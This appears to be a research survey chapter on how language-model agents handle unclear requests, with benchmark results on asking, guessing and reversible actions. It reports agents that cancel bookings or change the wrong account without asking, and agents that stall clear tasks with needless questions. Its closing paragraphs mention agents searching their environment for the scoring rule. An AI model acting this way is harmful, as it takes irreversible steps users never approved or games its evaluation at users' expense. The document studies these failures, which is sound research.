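In these experiments, a fixed model of the person determines how informative the person's actions are. More recent work lets the person adapt too. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best strategy depends on what the robot currently believes, and the meaning of each action depends on the person's whole strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the person does each round, and the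 person's preferences can change between rounds.

The owner's strategy matters too. Suppose the owner has only two words for the four rooms, and the robot learns which room is meant after its first step. If each word covers two rooms, the robot should always use the hall, and it earns 0.9. If one word means the kitchen and the other covers the remaining three rooms, the robot can go straight to the kitchen a quarter of the time, and it averages 0.925. The second convention is better, but only if the robot knows the owner is using it.

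*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison between asking and acting to language-model assistants. Its method, REVOIR, generates several readings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better the assistant would act after hearing them. The assistant asks only if this improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

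On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked.

REVOIR also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. In the house, suppose the doors don't lock and being sent from a wrong room to the right one reduces the reward by $x$. Acting on the instruction then earns $1-(1-q)x$, so asking first is better only if $k$ is below $(1-q)x$. With $q = 0.8$ and $x = 0.3$, $k$ must be below 0.06. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in a question-answering test. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. But the method considers only the next exchange and chooses between asking and acting. It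 doesn't separately estimate what the assistant would gain by waiting for the user to say more.

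## What language-model agents do with unclear requests

REVOIR calculates whether a question is worth asking. Most language-model assistants have no separate step for this, so their response to an unclear request depends mainly on their training and the prompt.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the records contain two reservations under that name. The assistant could respond in five ways, each with a rough counterpart in the four-room house:

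| Response | What the assistant does | Counterpart in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which reservation the user means | Ringing the bell |
| State an assumption and proceed | Cancels one and says which | Entering a room and announcing it |
| Answer several readings | Explains how to cancel each | The shelf |
| Take only reversible steps | Opens both reservations and cancels neither yet | The hall |
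| Commit silently | Cancels one without comment | Entering a room at random |

Of these responses, only taking reversible steps keeps options open the way waiting in the hall does. Asking seeks information. Stating an assumption helps if the user reads it while any mistake can still be fixed.

### How often models ask

In plain question answering, models almost always pick one meaning and answer. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Typically, more than 95% of replies contained an answer. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did it on only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

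Yet when Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. These rates overstate their ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because many also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, which was already old when the study appeared in May.

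Newer models ask much more often when they have tools that can change data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models on tasks where the agent should ask before changing anything. In 495 runs on ambiguous tasks, the agents asked first in 56.8%, changed data first in 38.8%, and did neither in 4.4%. The models also sometimes asked needlessly. On clear tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 17.3% of its runs with a question and the task undone, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

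Agents that write research reports rarely ask users to clarify their requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) began by examining what real users leave out. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote any question that got an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. The first version lacked scope (such as a period or place) in 45% of these cases, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

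Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents. The table shows the range across three benchmarks when they removed every such detail:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |

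The reports did 26–65% worse when scored against the original question. Their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could easily mistake a well-sourced answer to the wrong question for a good one.

In three of the four conditions, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice only the worst gaps, which would lower their scores anyway. The test also ended with the first report, so nobody could correct a wrong assumption.

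An agent can do well by covering several readings of a request if it gives the intended one enough space. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote about two different groups of fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. When they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", it discussed the original materials along with alternatives, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Wen and colleagues count a report that spells out several interpretations as stating an assumption, so they give no separate rate for covering several readings.

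Acting on several readings of a request is riskier than writing about them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the user named one record clearly and then another by a description that fitted two records. Across 36 models, the agent acted on the ambiguous description in 1,872 runs, and in 1,634 of those it acted on both matching records. In the flight example, the assistant would cancel both of Sophia Silva's reservations when the user had asked to cancel only one.

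### Removing details from long tasks

These rates don't show how much a question would have helped. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) measured this by removing information from tasks that agents could already do. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs).

First, a language model splits each task description into pieces of information and sorts them into four types: the goal, the constraints, the inputs, and the context needed to interpret the request. It rates each piece at 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is

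$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}),$$

so a critical file name that nobody could guess scores 1, and a critical one that an agent could easily infer scores 0. The system then deletes one or two pieces, replaces them with vague words such as "the file", or uses a generic phrase. The final benchmark uses deletion.

Next, agents attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues call the missing detail *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably fill the gap. They also remove cases where the deletion creates a different but complete task. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can do without asking for more detail.

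The next table shows success on MCP-Atlas, where a model passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds. In the columns marked "can ask", the agent had a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details.

| Model | Full task | One detail removed | One removed, can ask | Two details removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
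| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Three models scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models could complete. They also chose half of the altered tasks because agents always failed them without the missing detail. The drops in score therefore show how much a critical detail matters, not how often agents fail everyday requests.

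Opus 4.5 did seven points better with the question tool when two details were missing than when one was. Pu and colleagues suggest this is because the user had more to supply. But the one-detail and two-detail groups contain different tasks, and the percentages fit groups of only 38 and 62, so the difference means little. The recovery within each group is better evidence that asking helps. With two details missing, asking more than doubled Opus's success rate.

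Models differed widely in how often they used the tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas and 81% on the coding tasks, where asking raised its success from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its MCP-Atlas runs and never on the coding tasks. GPT-5.2 had the largest overall gain on both benchmarks, tied with Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, but its gain per question on MCP-Atlas was the smallest.

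Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be especially hard for agents, which often made a confident wrong guess about a phrase like "the file". They were more likely to detect the gap when the phrase was missing altogether. In the terms used earlier, an agent can mistake a vague phrase for a task label.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether agents ask fewer questions when asking is a burden. They gave Sonnet 4.5 different notes about the user and ran it 300 times with each note. The gain is the increase in the average share of intermediate goals reached, compared with runs without a question tool.

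| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions when the user was busy as when the user was waiting, and kept about two-thirds of the gain. It also asked more when the missing detail mattered. Its average ranged from 0.99 questions per run for outcome-critical gaps with the waiting user to 0.22 for benign gaps with the busy one. An agent that weighed the value of each question against the burden of interrupting the user would behave in roughly this way. But only the note described that burden, and the score had no penalty for asking. The test therefore shows that Sonnet follows a written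 instruction about interruptions, but not whether training had taught it to weigh them for itself.

### When no question is needed

An assistant that asks about every uncertainty would do well on many tests of ambiguity but would be exhausting to use. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark that penalises needless questions. In one setting, a group is choosing an apartment and the assistant doesn't know how one member ranks two of the options. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the assistant should choose it without asking.

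Let $p$ be any complete set of preferences that fits what the users have said, and $\Gamma(p)$ the set of acceptable actions under those preferences. The assistant should act if

$$\bigcap_p \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one action is acceptable under every possible $p$. If each case has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the assistant should ask. If the constraints rule out every action, more information about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose the cheapest permitted change to the constraints. When acceptable actions are the best ones, the condition for acting is the same as a zero value of knowing the task, as with the leak that might be under the sink or behind the dishwasher.

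The October benchmark has 4,320 tasks in matched pairs. In each pair, one task can be done as written and the other needs a question or a changed constraint. GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision on 92.6% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks that could be done as written. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on tasks that needed a question or a changed constraint. Claude 5 Sonnet's error rates were about 22% and 4%.

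These models tended to ask too much, whereas those in Su and Cardie's test hardly ever asked. Both the models and the prompts differ. Li, Lin and colleagues' prompt lists asking as a permitted response, which may suggest that some questions are expected.

The benchmark's rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If the two rankings led to apartments that were almost equally good, a sensible assistant might pick one instead of interrupting its user, and the benchmark would count that as an error. This can't explain the main result, though, because most of the errors were needless interventions.

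### Steps that can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how reversible they are. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible, because the agent can delete it. Sending an email is only compensable, meaning the agent can send a correction but can't unsend the original. Settling a payment may be irreversible. If the user later changes the request, an email that conflicts with the new request causes some unavoidable loss, and an irreversible payment that conflicts with it makes the new request impossible to satisfy fully, however well the agent replans.

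They also tested a method for handling requests that the user revises partway through a task. It goes back to the earliest conflicting step that the agent can't exactly undo, compensates for what it can, and continues from there. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method did about as well as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. Because it starts only when the revision arrives, the tests don't show whether an agent would put off an irreversible step because a revision might be coming, which is what option value predicts.

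Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing this. They gave agents requests like the Sophia Silva one, along with an action tool whose effects were described as permanent, and varied what a search revealed about a second matching record. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking.

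| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When nothing showed that a second record existed, even the newest models acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better without also asking more often when requests are clear. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one or two records match, it must be equally likely to act without asking first in both cases. The robot in the hallway had the same limitation when its view was identical for every chore.

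When given just a count of two, the newest models opened the second record every time and never acted, while most of the earlier models acted on the record in front of them. Adding a line to the prompt that told agents not to choose for the user reduced how often the earlier models acted in the count condition from 54% to 9%. However, with that line, 16 of the 36 also stopped acting on most clear requests, and only seven properly limited their action to clear requests.

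Zhao and colleagues then told 13 of the earlier models that the action could be undone at any time and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Some agents that had held back now acted much more often. In the test with two commands, for example, the rate at which they acted rose by 21–44 points for four of them. This is reasonable because an agent gives up few options by making a guess it can easily reverse, as in the version of the house where the doors don't lock.

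Guessing with a reversible action is reasonable only if someone finds out about a wrong guess in time to reverse it. With the count of two, 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs. The reversible action keeps the option of correcting a mistake open, but a user who doesn't know that the agent guessed has no reason to use the undo tool. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the newest models.

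Agents also take irreversible steps before making an easy check. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight first, then found that no suitable seat was available and reported the problem. Checking for seats first would have had no side effects and left the original booking in place.

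Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in July on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, while an agent acting at random would get both right in at most 25%. Only two of the eight triggers for refusing or asking are ambiguous or missing information, so the test measures restraint in general more than how agents handle unclear requests.

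Asking helps only if the user's answer distinguishes between the possibilities. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, the earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. In these shop tests, the newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten followed an answer that didn't distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that did.

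### Does training on single replies teach guessing?

Suppose a model receives a request with two equally likely meanings, writes one reply, and gets a score for that reply. A guess is right half the time. Asking a question or only preparing reversible steps scores nothing, because the episode ends before the user can clarify. The chance of disclosure in the earlier formula for ambiguous instructions is therefore zero. A model trained this way would learn to guess, even if it could recognise the ambiguity.

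Some of the evidence fits. Without supporting passages, the models in Su and Cardie's test averaged 46% on ambiguous questions and 54% on clear ones, so ambiguity made guessing only a little less successful. A reply that only asked a question would have scored nothing. The behavior of the research agents also fits. DR Tulu doesn't support follow-up messages, so asking a question ends the run without a report. DR Tulu asked in at most 1% of runs, while GPT-5.4, a general model using the same tools, asked in up to 18%. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

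A better test adds the missing turns. In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng did this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model could ask a simulated user up to three questions before giving its final answer. The main test used questions about financial tables, such as one that asks for an amount without specifying the year.

They started with a model trained to imitate example conversations and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. They also tried two further rewards. One measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer $y^*$:

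$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it}).$$

If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward at a weight of 0.3. The other is a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the query is labeled "ambiguous", with a penalty of 0.3 for not asking in that case or for asking when the query is clear.

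| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Several turns, reward for the final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| The same, plus reward for helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| The same, plus bonus for asking when ambiguous | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All of these rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

(The fourth row has the bonus but not the reward for helpful replies.)

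Rewarding the final answer over several turns led the model to ask questions on fewer than one ambiguous query in eleven, so the missing turns were not the whole explanation. This low rate also wasn't the best policy for that reward, because the model trained with all the rewards asked far more often and gave better final answers.

Training probably failed to find the better policy. The starting model almost never asked questions, and the learning algorithm compares only five attempts at each query. If a model asks 1% of the time, about 95% of these groups of five contain no question to reinforce. Early questions may also be too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng describe a prompted model that asked for "more context", got back a paraphrase of the original query, and then answered wrongly. The robot that went to the hall before it understood the announcement had a similar problem.

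The extra rewards solve this by reinforcing questions directly, so the rate of 87.3% doesn't show that a model will learn on its own that asking is useful. Only about 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, and at that share, about three in five of the fully trained model's questions would be about queries that were already clear. The simulated user always answered cooperatively, and asking was penalized only when the query was clear. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on, the model asked clarifying questions 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

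In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) got a smaller benefit with fewer questions. They trained a separate model to intervene after an agent's tool calls and question the user if needed. They rewarded the model according to how much the exchange raised the probability of the user's true goal. Their simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that vague questions would not be rewarded. Across five agents, the method raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. In one comparison, training reduced the average number of interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 and raised success from 14.9% to 17.8%.

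### Other explanations for guessing

Models may also guess because they imitate confident text. Most writers know what they mean, and an earlier section showed that a policy imitating informed experts picks a goal instead of waiting or asking. Li, Wu and Meng's imitation stage suggests this habit can persist. It used about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, yet the resulting model never asked one in the main test. More or better examples might still work.

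Su and Cardie propose that a model may learn to hide its doubts because human raters tend to reward answers that seem helpful, but they did not test this. Their explanation is a variant of the single-reply explanation, with the difference that a rater could give a good question a high score even if nobody ever answered it.

When Deng and colleagues replaced their reward with a language model's judgment of question quality, average success fell to 13.2%, below the 15.4% that the agent achieved without asking questions. Apparently, a question can look good without being useful. However, the fall came entirely from a set of 50 airline tasks, and a model's judgment may differ from a person's.

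Some agents may not check enough. Zhao and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at different levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, it looked up the second record 8% of the time and acted in 95% of runs. At high effort, it looked it up 95% of the time and acted in 3% of runs, though it still acted almost every time when there was only one record. The weights were the same at every level, so a difference in what training had rewarded can't explain the change. Training may still have influenced how the model used its extra reasoning.

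The newest models also don't fit well with a general rule that training teaches models to guess. In Zhao and colleagues' test, they never acted when the search counted or listed a second record. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6 Astra intervened too often, even though most of those tasks were single exchanges. The single-reply explanation is a good reason why a model might never learn to ask. However, the later turns alone did little to correct this in Qwen2.5-7B, and other kinds of training evidently can correct it.

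### Clear requests with unknown scoring

Even when a request is clear, the agent may not know the scoring rule. For example, a robot told to put the toolbox "in the study" doesn't know that it will lose reward for leaving the toolbox on the desk.

Li, Lin and colleagues found an example by accident. In 720 of their tasks, the constraints ruled out every action, and the model had to propose a change and then an action that would work after it. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in all 720, but none of its replies passed the full check. The checker looked for the action in a particular field, which the prompt had not consistently specified, and Astra left that field empty or omitted it. Some of the replies the researchers inspected gave the action in a different field.

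They then ran a smaller set of tasks with and without an explicit description of the required reply. Astra made both decisions correctly in 98.3% of matched pairs with the description, compared with 76.7% without it. All of its replies were readable in both versions, so the description changed what the model decided as well as how it presented the decision. Even an explicit format can leave part of the rule unclear. In a related test, the checker rejected 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first replies because they put formatting marks around the required data.

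Waiting doesn't help in these cases, because the agent learns how it was scored only afterwards, if at all. It can instead look for a compromise, such as a reply that satisfies several plausible checkers. For example, Wen and colleagues' research agents never saw the list of points a good report should cover, so writing a broad report could be a sensible way to score on more of them.

An agent with access to the computer system around it could also seek information by looking for the scoring rule. Telling agents the rule would remove this reason to search, but would also make it easier for them to aim for a high score at the expense of what the user wanted.
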